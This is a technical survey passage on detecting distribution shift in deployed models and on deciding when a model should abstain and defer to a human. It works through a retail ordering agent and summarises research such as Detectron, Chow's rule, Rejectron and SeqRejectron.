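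Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking a few outcomes to find out whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, get the correct labels for the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and measure the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. The retailer could similarly ask one store for an early sales count on the ten products whose inputs have changed most.

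Testing 10,000 unchanged products separately at the 5% level produces about 500 false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose five products have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, and the shop sets the limit at 10%. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.02, the next with 0.04, and so on up to 0.10. It flags the first three products, because the third p-value is the last one below its threshold. In a demonstration on space shuttle data with a limit of 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the procedure caught 99% of the anomalies.

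### Disagreement among models

Several models trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the data constrain their forecasts, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a shop's five models forecast demand of 98, 101, 100, 103 and 99 in an ordinary week, a standard deviation of about 2. For a half-price sale with no precedent, they forecast 150, 210, 180, 120 and 240, a standard deviation of 42. When the forecasts differ this much, the shop can ask a buyer to check the order before placing it.

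*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested how reliable such signals remain as the data change. It evaluated 95% intervals from 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, first on data like the training data, then under a mild shift toward one end of a variable such as temperature, and then under a hard shift, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. The table shows average coverage for four of the methods, including the best and worst under hard shift among the 11 that always give an interval.

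| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% |

The Gaussian process, which becomes less certain for inputs further from its training data, kept the most coverage partly by giving very wide intervals, which under hard shift spanned an average of two-thirds of the full range of outcomes. The neural networks' intervals were too narrow to show how large the errors were, but their width still helped identify the worst forecasts, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error size across datasets.

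Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Once an input exceeds the highest value in the training data, a decision tree's prediction stops changing with that input. In one of the datasets, the training buildings had window glazing of at most 25%. For buildings with 40% glazing, a forest of 300 trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square meter, the same as at 25%. The actual average was 25.4, and the forest's 95% intervals contained only 2% of the outcomes.

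Giving each model different inputs makes it less likely that they all fail together. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot controllers in which each network received a random subset of the sensor readings. A broken sensor affected only some of the networks, and the others helped correct them. Ensembles in which every network received all the readings couldn't recover. The shop could run one model without the promotion calendar and another without prices, so that a broken data feed would make their forecasts disagree. If the shop also retrains the models toward their common forecast, as Lemmel and colleagues do, it should record the disagreement first, because retraining reduces it whether or not the common forecast is right.

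A monitor can train a model to disagree with the deployed one rather than wait for models to disagree on their own. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes one such method, the Detectron, which trains a new model to give the right answers on the old training data but contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. With ten new inputs, each contradiction has 1/11 the weight of a training answer, so all ten together count for less than one training answer. When the new inputs resemble the training data, the new model can't contradict the deployed one on many of them without also getting training answers wrong. Contradiction is easy on unfamiliar inputs because the training data don't determine the answers.

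The Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model. It repeats the procedure on 100 samples of old inputs to measure how much disagreement is normal, and raises an alarm if the new inputs produce more disagreement than 95% of those samples did. A second version measures how evenly the models' average probabilities are spread across the possible answers. The table compares this version with an ordinary ensemble scored the same way. Both methods have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

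| Data | Method | 10 new inputs | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Heart patients in other countries | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| A newly collected set of object photos | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 33% | 52% | 68% |

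On the heart data, the Detectron used boosted trees and the ordinary ensemble used neural networks, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. All three shifts lowered the deployed model's accuracy, so these results don't show how often the Detectron would ignore a harmless shift. The Detectron handles only classification, so a shop would have to adapt it before using it on demand forecasts.

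*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a disagreement monitor that doesn't need the training data once the model is in use. Under certain assumptions, it reliably detects harmful shifts and rarely raises false alarms on harmless ones. In tests, its detection rate varied more from run to run, so it needed more careful tuning.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

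An estimate of accuracy is easier to act on than an alarm about inputs. Suppose the agent's forecasts have been within tolerance in 95% of ordinary weeks and 45% of promotion weeks. With a promotion one week in ten, its overall accuracy is 90%. If the new calendar has a promotion every other week, the shop can calculate its expected accuracy before the first sale as 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%. This method, called importance weighting, uses the same weights as WATCH but applies them to past hits and misses.

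The accuracy of the estimate depends on the past results it uses. In the earlier reweighting example, one past promotion week had a weight of 5 and nine other weeks had about 0.56 each. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 100/27.8, or 3.6. The shop is judging its forecasts on the equivalent of fewer than four weeks. If it has never held a half-price sale, it has no comparable weeks to reweight for one.

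Other methods use the model's confidence. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed choosing a confidence cutoff so that the share of old forecasts above it equals the model's known accuracy. If 90% of old forecasts were right and 90% had confidence above 0.7, the cutoff is 0.7. If only 75% of new forecasts are above it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes methods that train a second model to predict accuracy from the shift in the data. The second model learns from many labeled datasets, using each one's measured shift from the training data and the first model's actual accuracy on it. The paper extends this to new models by adjusting the predictor with a small amount of labeled data.

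*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that reweighting methods commonly assume the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. The paper considers cases where the population changes and data errors appear at the same time. For example, a promotion might start in the same week that a faulty feed starts recording prices in cents. The reweighted estimate would then be based on a price of $1,000 for a $10 product.

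### Two worlds with the same inputs

No method that uses only inputs can reveal a pure concept shift. Suppose every other week has a promotion, and the calendar is the agent's only input. The agent learned when demand was 150 units in promotion weeks and 50 in other weeks, so it forecasts those amounts. If the two demand levels swap, every forecast goes from exactly right to wrong by 100 units, but the calendar pattern stays the same.

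The calendar is the same in both worlds, and so are the forecasts, the model's confidence and the disagreement among any other models trained in world A. A monitor that uses only these signals is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in world A, it also has a 5% chance of detecting the failure in world B. An accuracy estimate based on these signals is also the same in both worlds, although the true accuracy is 100% in world A and zero in world B. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 percentage points in both, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

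The argument doesn't apply if the inputs include last week's sales, because those are outcomes and would differ between the worlds.

One of Lawal and colleagues' datasets contains readings from a low-cost air sensor beside an Italian road, which the models used to predict carbon monoxide. The models were trained on data up to the end of November 2004. Their typical error then doubled, because winter weather and the sensor's aging had changed how its readings related to carbon monoxide levels. The neural networks' coverage was at least 93% on held-out data from before December, but stayed between 77% and 84% from December to March. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range. The distribution of inputs had still changed, since reweighting reduced the effective sample size from 579 to 33. Comparing inputs could therefore have shown that conditions had changed,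 but not that the errors had doubled.

### One-step surprise

An agent can get some feedback early by predicting what it will observe next. The gap between this prediction and the observation is its one-step surprise. The extra one-week forecasts suggested earlier work this way. The shop's agent can get feedback even sooner by predicting tomorrow's sales and checking them tomorrow night.

Suppose the shop normally sells 14 units a day and a rival cuts this to 7. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent purchases, each day after the drop adds an average of 2.15 to the CUSUM score. The score reaches the threshold of 9.21 in four or five days, more than three weeks before the first four-week forecast can be scored. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to this signal because daily sales are outcomes, though not the ones the order was based on.

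Many robots and game-playing programs predict one step ahead with a world model, a learned simulation of how their surroundings respond to their actions. *Worth Remembering* (2026) traces the use of prediction error back to early programs that explored wherever their predictions were poor. It also describes a more recent system that uses prediction error to detect distribution shift after deployment. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) measures surprise as the divergence between the model's estimates of the next state before and after it receives the new observation. For normal distributions this is the Δ²/2 given earlier, so with a standard deviation of 4, a revision from 14 to 13 gives 0.03 and a revision from 14 to 6 gives 2. In the experiments, surprise grew in proportion to the noise added to the observations and rose when sensors failed. The agent used surprise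 to identify and ignore sensors that were probably faulty.

Almost every observation is unexpected for an agent that has just begun training. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) replaces a hand-set threshold with a bound calculated from the model's predictions with and without its memory and latest observation. At the start of training, this rule flagged every new observation as novel, but the model soon learned to predict its environment.

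Surprise can also rise because of changes that don't matter. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) changed the colors in simulated scenes while keeping every object's position and movement the same, and the prediction error of one world model, LeWorldModel, rose. The paper also compared color changes with giving the model the wrong action, so that its prediction no longer matched what happened. The color changes were chosen to alter the image by a similar amount. For the larger changes, color raised the error more than the wrong action did. A camera that counts a shop's stock could give the same kind of false alarm after the shelves are repainted.

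Slow changes, by contrast, barely affect the error in next-day forecasts. Suppose demand falls by 0.5% a day and the agent predicts each day's sales from the day before. At 14 units a day, the fall adds only 0.07 units to the daily error, far less than the normal variation. But a four-week forecast that assumes steady demand will be about 15% too high, and after 20 weeks demand will have halved. The agent can catch this by also comparing today's sales with what it predicted four weeks ago, but each of those forecasts takes four weeks to check.

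### Failure detectors for robots

A robot can fail even when each step goes roughly as predicted, for example by carrying an object to the wrong place. Researchers have therefore built monitors meant to predict, while the robot is still working, whether the whole task will fail.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent version learns to transform ordinary observations into random noise centered on zero, and scores each new observation by its distance from zero after the same transformation. FAIL-Detect uses conformal prediction to set a limit on the score at each moment of the task, so that a successful run under familiar conditions has only a small, preset chance of ever exceeding it.

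Xu and colleagues tested several scoring methods on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best method in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A user who has to choose one method in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished.

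On the real robots, most scoring methods did worse in unfamiliar conditions, such as a crumpled towel next to a spatula the robot had never encountered. Some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Using successful runs from the new conditions to recalibrate the limits helped, but that requires knowing which runs succeeded.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on both successful and failed runs. The detector uses the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to estimate the chance that the task is failing. In simulation, on tasks it hadn't trained on, one version gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one in 78% of pairs, compared with 74% for the best alternative. For scores based on the controller's own output probabilities, the figure was only 54% to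 62%. In two failures on a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper, which was too late to prevent the failure, though an alarm at that point could still prevent further damage.

Another approach checks whether successive plans agree. A robot usually plans more moves than it makes before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ a lot, the controller may be unreliable. In the *SAFE* tests, this check ranked 85% of pairs correctly for one controller on new tasks but only 48% for another. However, the tests used ten sampled plans per step instead of the 256 in the original method. The check can also miss a controller that sticks to a bad plan, so the Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds a second model that uses video of the robot to assess whether the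 task is progressing. The shop can compare overlapping forecasts too. If the agent forecast 100 units for the last week of June and a week later forecasts 60 for the same week, a buyer can ask why before any of those sales take place.

These detectors are models too, so a regime change can also make them fail. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot controllers and switched the task and the controller's version with no signal to the monitor. A fixed monitor ranked 62% of pairs of runs correctly on its original task but only 54% after the switch, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing its alarm threshold couldn't improve the ranking, because the threshold doesn't affect which runs get higher scores.

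Their own monitor adjusts its final layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded, and ranked 66% of pairs correctly after the switch. Retraining the whole monitor at the exact moment of the switch got 61% of pairs right. In simulation, the adjustments improved the ranking by 2 to 5 percentage points in four of five tests and made no clear difference in the fifth. This works for a robot because each run ends within minutes, so its result can improve the warnings for the next run. The shop's monitor would have to wait four weeks for each result.

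## Declining to act under distribution shift

After a warning that conditions have changed, the agent still has to decide what to do with this Monday's orders. For each one, it can act on its forecast or abstain and leave the order to a buyer. Giving a model this choice is called selective prediction. Research on it goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in 1957 and later worked out when a model should abstain.

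### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong order costs the shop $100, and passing an order to the buyer costs $15 of her time. If the agent's forecast is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × $100 on average. Acting is cheaper than deferring when this is less than $15, so p has to be above 85%. In general, Chow's rule is to act only if

p > 1 − (cost of deferring)/(cost of an error)

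An agent that is right 90% of the time should place the order. If it is right only 45% of the time in promotion weeks, it should leave those weeks' orders to the buyer. For a large order where a mistake costs $1,500, the accuracy it needs to order on its own rises to 99%.

The agent only needs to know whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if deferring costs a fifth as much as an error, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of deferring can vary from case to case. If the buyer is on holiday and a replacement costs $60 per order, the threshold falls to 40%.

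The buyer's own mistakes add to the $15 cost of deferring. If she gets 5% of orders wrong, deferring costs $20 on average and the threshold is 80%.

### Error and answer rate

A shop that doesn't know its costs can still estimate how abstaining would affect the agent's error rate. It sorts past forecasts by confidence and tries a range of cutoffs. For each one, it plots the error rate among the forecasts above the cutoff against the answer rate, the share of cases the agent would answer.

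Suppose the shop sells 80 staples, with forecasts that are right 95% of the time, and 20 seasonal items, with forecasts that are right 70% of the time. The agent's confidence matches these figures. If it answers everything, its error rate is 10%. The rate falls to 7.8% if it drops ten of the seasonal items, and to 5% if it answers only the staples. A perfect ordering would put the ten wrong forecasts last, so the agent could answer 90% of cases without an error. If the ordering were random, the error rate would be 10% at every answer rate.

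If overall accuracy is a and the least confident tenth of forecasts has accuracy x, dropping that tenth raises accuracy by (a − x)/9. The gain can't exceed a/9, and it is negative if the dropped forecasts are right more often than average.

Under familiar conditions, the gain can come close to this limit. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) ranked the completed tasks of language-model agents by estimated confidence and dropped the bottom 10%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points. In one setting it rose from 80.5% to 89.2%, close to the 89.4% that a perfect ranking would have given, so nearly all the dropped tasks were failures.

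*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between a selective classifier's actual accuracy-coverage curve and the perfect one to five possible sources. The first four are unpredictable outcomes, a model that is too simple, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, and a small test sample. The fifth covers practical problems such as incomplete training and distribution shift.

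They also show that recalibration does little to improve the ranking. If a correction turns every 95% into 85% and every 70% into 60%, the staples still come first, so the error rate at each answer rate stays the same. Recalibration matters for Chow's rule, though, because that rule compares the confidence itself with a threshold. In their tests on small photos, a standard recalibration method made the stated probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

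### How shift breaks the rule

Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, but the agent has only an estimate from old data. Suppose a rival opens and sells the same staples. The agent's staple forecasts are now right 40% of the time, but it still gives them 95% confidence. Its seasonal forecasts are still right 70% of the time.

With a threshold of 85%, the agent keeps ordering all 80 staples and defers the seasonal items. Before the change, this cost $700 a week ($400 for four wrong orders and $300 for the buyer). Now it costs $5,100, while deferring everything would cost $1,500.

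The confidence ranking is wrong too. Dropping ten seasonal items, which still have the least confident forecasts, lowers accuracy from 46% to 43%. If deferring cost $40, the best plan would be to order the seasonal items and defer the staples. Recalibration that keeps the old order cannot produce that plan. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) investigates when abstaining on low confidence steadily helps and when it can do harm.

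A model's confidence can also stay too high while still being useful for ranking its answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the video frames given to Google's Gemini to a third. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly, although dropping its least confident answers still reduced errors. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore let through many answers based on much less evidence.

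Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photos with artificial damage such as noise and blur, and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset with test images from a different hospital. These classifiers abstain when their confidence is low, and ideally they would abstain on their wrong answers first. Their accuracy on the cases they answered fell further below that ideal as the damage to the photos grew, and the change of hospital also widened the gap. The classifiers had become confident about wrong answers, so abstaining no longer left them with the easy cases.

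Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the effect of dropping the least confident 10% of predictions from 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. As severity rose, the average gain from dropping those predictions fell to about zero. The gain turned slightly negative for one model under cloud and for three under sensor noise.

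Part of this fall was unavoidable, because a less accurate model has less to gain. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the most that a perfect ordering could have added by dropping 10%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 9.3 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 7.3 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 |
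| Sensor noise, level 5 | 8% | 0.9 |

At the highest levels of cloud and noise, abstaining on a tenth of cases could hardly have helped. But the ranking by confidence also got worse. Lehmann and colleagues report its average gap to the perfect curve over all answer rates, which was 3.8 points on clean images, 18.7 at cloud level 3 and 20.1 at level 5. At the same levels of accuracy, a random ordering would have had gaps of roughly 15, 37 and 28 points. Ranking by confidence therefore removed about three-quarters of the gap on clean images, half at level 3 and less than a third at level 5.

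Three common remedies didn't restore calibration. Rescaling confidence with clean data left calibration under cloud about as poor as before. Ensembles helped somewhat at level 3 but made at least one model worse at level 5. A Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Real clouds and sensor faults may behave differently from simulated ones. Full retraining might also give different results, since Lehmann and colleagues trained only a small final classifier on top of each fixed model. They suggest looking for signs of shift in a model's internal representation of the image instead of in its confidence.

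### Declining where consistent models disagree

An agent can also decide when to abstain without using its confidence. Detectron, described earlier, raises an alarm about a whole batch of inputs when models that fit the old data disagree about them. An older method, Rejectron, uses this kind of disagreement to choose which cases to decline.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents Rejectron, an algorithm for yes-or-no predictions. It receives old cases with their outcomes and new cases without them. The new cases can differ from the old ones in any way, and an adversary may choose them, but the true rule linking inputs to outcomes must stay the same and be among the rules the learner considers.

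Suppose the agent has to predict whether a promotion will sell out the usual stock, which in fact happens if the discount exceeds some level. In past promotions, the stock never sold out at discounts of up to 10% and always did at discounts of 30% or more. Any level between 10% and 30% fits these data, and the agent picks 20% as its base rule.

The shop now plans 100 promotions, 25 with discounts between 10% and 20% and 15 with discounts between 20% and 30%. Rejectron searches for a rule that agrees with the base rule on every past promotion but contradicts it on as many new ones as possible. A level of 10% contradicts it on 25 promotions, so the agent declines to answer for discounts between 10% and 20%. Rejectron searches the remaining promotions and finds that a level of 30% contradicts the base rule on 15 more, so the agent declines those too. The search then stops, because no rule that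 agrees with the base rule on every past promotion contradicts it on more than 5% of promotions, the limit the shop has set. The agent answers the other 60.

This works because the true rule is one of the rules searched. If the base rule were wrong on more than 5% of the promotions it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on those promotions and agree with it on all the past ones, so the search would have continued. Each round removes more than 5% of the new cases, so the search ends in fewer than 20 rounds.

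Rejectron requires access to the new cases because any rare mistake can become common after the distribution shifts. If the base rule is wrong about 15% discounts and the marketing department schedules nothing else, the agent is wrong every time. A method that sets its abstention rule in advance can't account for which rare mistakes will become common.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove limits on the share of new cases the agent answers wrongly and the share of cases like the old ones it would decline. For the one-threshold rule in this example, with 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases, there is at least a 95% chance that these shares are at most 19% and 9%. With 100,000 of each, the limits are about 6% and 3%. The researchers show that halving the limits requires about four times as much data in the worst case, compared with about twice as much for ordinary learning without a shift.

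The guarantee depends on the form of the rule. The agent would make a prediction for a 60% discount even if it had never tried one above 40%, because every rule in the search predicts that the product will sell out. If customers take a huge discount as a sign of poor quality, the agent is wrong, and comparing the candidate rules won't reveal the error.

Demand is also too noisy for any rule to fit it perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available rule is wrong in a share η of cases, both before and after the shift, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and unnecessary refusals below a constant times √η. √η is 10% when η is 1% and 32% when η is 10%, so a reordering agent that normally misses one forecast in ten is a difficult case for this theory.

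*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires near-best performance instead of perfect fit. The method uses half of the data to find the policy that earns the most and all others that come close. For each close competitor, it builds a version of the top policy that abstains where the two disagree, then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions. If abstaining is worth slightly more than a random choice, the upper bound on the shortfall relative to the best policy that never abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, so 100 times as much data makes the bound about 100 times smaller. Without that advantage, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the same increase in data makes it about 10 times smaller. The paper also shows that abstaining protects against small shifts in the data.

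### Stopping in the middle of a task

Rejectron treats each case separately, but an agent's orders are connected because this week's order changes next week's stock. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to an agent that performs a sequence of actions and may stop partway. Its method, SeqRejectron, learns by imitating an expert.

Suppose the expert is the shop's buyer, and one run is a quarter of 13 weekly orders for one product. The agent has complete records of her runs under the old conditions. Under the new conditions, it has records of the stock and sales she saw but not of her orders, though a shop would probably have those too. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a new city, where dashcam videos show the road but not how the driver steered.

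They require the agent to be both complete and sound. It is complete if it rarely stops under the old conditions. It is sound if, under the new conditions, its actions before stopping are nearly as good as the expert's would have been over the same steps. Soundness alone would allow a useless agent that stops at once, while completeness alone would allow one that never stops and may do great damage.

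A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. For policies without randomness, SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. It keeps every candidate policy that matches all the buyer's recorded orders.
2. It picks any one of these as the base policy.
3. It uses the runs from the new conditions to find small sets of other surviving policies, called validators. For each surviving policy, a set drawn at random must rarely object to the base policy later than that policy would.
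4. It draws several of these sets and combines them.
5. The agent follows the base policy and stops before the first order on which any validator disagrees.

The buyer's own policy is assumed to be among the survivors. If the validators object no later than her policy would, she would have placed every order the agent placed, so the agent's extra cost is zero.

A few validators are enough because of an argument similar to the rank argument behind conformal prediction. If someone draws eleven policies from the same distribution, each is equally likely to object first, so the chance that the eleventh objects before the other ten is at most 1/11. Goel and colleagues use this to prove that the size of the validator sets depends only on how often they may object too late, not on the number of candidates or the length of the run. Applying Rejectron separately to each of the 13 orders could require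 about 169 (13²) times as many runs.

Their Corollary 1 gives the amount of data. Let N be the number of candidate policies, δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and n the number of runs from each set of conditions. Let k be log₂(5/δ), rounded up, and

η = √(6k ln(N)/n)

If n is at least 6k ln(N), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the stopping rate under the old conditions is at most 6η. The extra cost under the new conditions, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run, is also at most 6η.

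For a million candidates and 95% confidence, k is 7 and ln(N) is 13.8. A target of 10% means that η is 1/60, so

n = 6 × 7 × 13.8 × 60² ≈ 2.09 million

The agent needs about 2.09 million runs with the buyer's orders and as many without them. A retailer with 10,000 products would take 52 years to collect either set. A target of 20% requires a quarter as many runs. Increasing the number of candidates from a million to a trillion only doubles the number of runs needed.

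The corollary uses a simple setting of the method and equal amounts of both kinds of data, but the paper's more general Theorem 1 allows other choices. With η set to 0.04, about 50,000 runs with orders and 470,000 without them meet the same 10% target. The retailer could collect the first set in 15 months, but the second would still take almost 12 years. The theorem also assumes that runs are independent, and runs for products that share a promotion calendar aren't.

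The 10% is also less strict than it sounds. If the worst possible quarter costs $10,000 per product, the guarantee permits an average extra cost of $1,000.

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version with only 30 expert demonstrations from the old conditions. They set the agent to stop in at most 5% of trial runs under those conditions, and the expert finished any run in which it stopped. Under the new conditions, an agent that never stops performs worse than the expert, and the last column shows how much of that gap closed when the agent could stop and hand over to the expert.

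| Task | Change | Runs stopped under old conditions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | Harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway (Atari game) | Harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders (Atari game) | Harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 1.6% | 51% |

Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only in the pendulum task, where a random set of the same size left 27% of the gap open. In the other tasks, a random set and a simple vote among the models did about as well. Training the validators to disagree with the base policy mattered more. In the walking task, ordinary copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap.

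The method failed when trouble didn't lead to unfamiliar situations. When the agent was shoved once at the start of a walk, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over control late did worse than letting the agent continue.

### Unfamiliar cases mixed into a stream

Rejectron and SeqRejectron need a collection of data from the new conditions before the agent starts, but a working agent often meets ordinary and unfamiliar cases in the same stream. Surbhi Goel and other researchers introduced a model of this in 2023. An adversary may insert any number of cases into a stream of ordinary ones, and the agent can't tell which they are. The agent is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary case, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. Yu and Blanchard (2026) point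 out in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that this differs from Chow's setting, where every abstention is penalized.

The problem is much easier if the agent knows how ordinary cases are distributed. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this case. In the discount example, the agent first guesses in the disputed range between 10% and 30%, because each wrong guess reduces the remaining uncertainty, as the method measures it, by at least a quarter. Once ordinary promotions almost never fall in the disputed range, the agent abstains there. Over 10,000 promotions, it makes at most 32 mistakes and on average at most two unnecessary abstentions, even if most of the promotions are inserted.

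If the agent doesn't know the ordinary distribution, it has to trade mistakes against abstentions. In February 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first method for this case that works for any class of rules with limited complexity, provided the adversary chooses its cases in advance. When the two kinds of error are balanced, mistakes and unnecessary abstentions each grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T cases. In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √T and proved that no method can do better, apart from constant factors. Ignoring those factors and the complexity of the rule, 10,000 cases give about 1,000 errors of each kind with the February method and 100 with the November one. To make only 10 mistakes over those cases, an agent has to accept about 1,000 unnecessary abstentions.

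The limits in the November result are nearly the same for agents that never learn the outcomes of the cases they declined. The guarantees are much weaker if the adversary reacts to the agent, as a rival might by watching what the shop stocks. For rules that add up ten weighted inputs, the limit on abstentions includes a factor of 10⁵, so it is of little use in a run of 10,000 cases.

In all these results, the true rule stays fixed and every outcome follows it exactly. They therefore apply to a shop that keeps receiving requests for unfamiliar products, but not to one whose customers have changed their habits.

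### Learning the threshold from partial feedback

Conformal abstention sets the confidence threshold from past errors, much as conformal prediction sets the width of an interval. Its guarantee can limit either the chance that the model answers a given case wrongly or the error rate among the answers it gives. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that one common version limits only the first. If an agent handles 100 orders, places 20 and gets 10 of those wrong, the first rate is 10% and the second is 50%. Rejectron also limits the first rate.

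Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, limit the second rate without assuming anything about how the data change. Their method, ExAUL, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. It keeps weights on 1,000 possible thresholds, draws one at random according to the weights, and answers if its confidence is at least that threshold. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to an error or an abstention, with a larger penalty for errors.

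The method can update many thresholds from one piece of feedback. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8, the threshold is 0.6, and the answer turns out to be wrong. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same wrong answer, so the method penalizes all of them. If the model had abstained, the feedback would have shown only that higher thresholds would also have made it abstain, not whether the answer was right.

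The guarantee is useful only with many cases. With 30,000 cases, an error target of 10% and 95% confidence, a model that answers half of them could still have an error rate of about 24% among its answers under the bound. The bound gets weaker as the model answers fewer cases.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on language models that answered trivia questions and then harder questions from web searches. After the switch, ExAUL kept the error rate under control, while a version that updated only one threshold at a time let it rise sharply. But the guarantee covers the whole stream, not each part. When the target was 10% and 80% of the questions were harder ones, the error rate was 11% to 14%. Across different mixtures, it stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the easier ones. A shop could meet its overall target while the agent gets one in five promotions wrong.

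The shop can avoid some of this problem by having the agent record a forecast even when it abstains and the buyer places the order. As long as her order doesn't affect demand and the shelf doesn't run empty, the shop can score that forecast later and get full feedback from every abstention.

### An agent that stops almost everywhere

The guarantees for Rejectron and SeqRejectron limit how often the agent stops under the old conditions, but under the new ones it may stop all the time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift can make SeqRejectron stop in nearly every run.

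When a shift is mild, there is a limit on how often an agent declines to act. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share of new cases it declines is at most the share of old cases it declines plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. If promotions go from one week in ten to every other week, and promotion weeks otherwise look as before, the distance is 0.4, so an agent that declines 1% of old weeks declines at most 41% of new ones. A second bound is tighter here. No kind of week has become more than five times as common, so the agent declines at most 5 × 1% = 5% of new weeks.

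SeqRejectron's limit on how often an agent stops weakens quickly because it compares whole runs. If promotions fall at random over 13 weeks, the same change in the calendar gives a distance of at least 0.92. An agent that stops in 1% of old runs could then stop in 93% of new ones and still be within the limit. The actual share may be much lower, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

The experiments don't settle the matter either, because their main score counts stops only under the old conditions and the final result only under the new ones. An agent that immediately handed the expert every run under the new conditions would close 100% of the gap without attempting the task itself.

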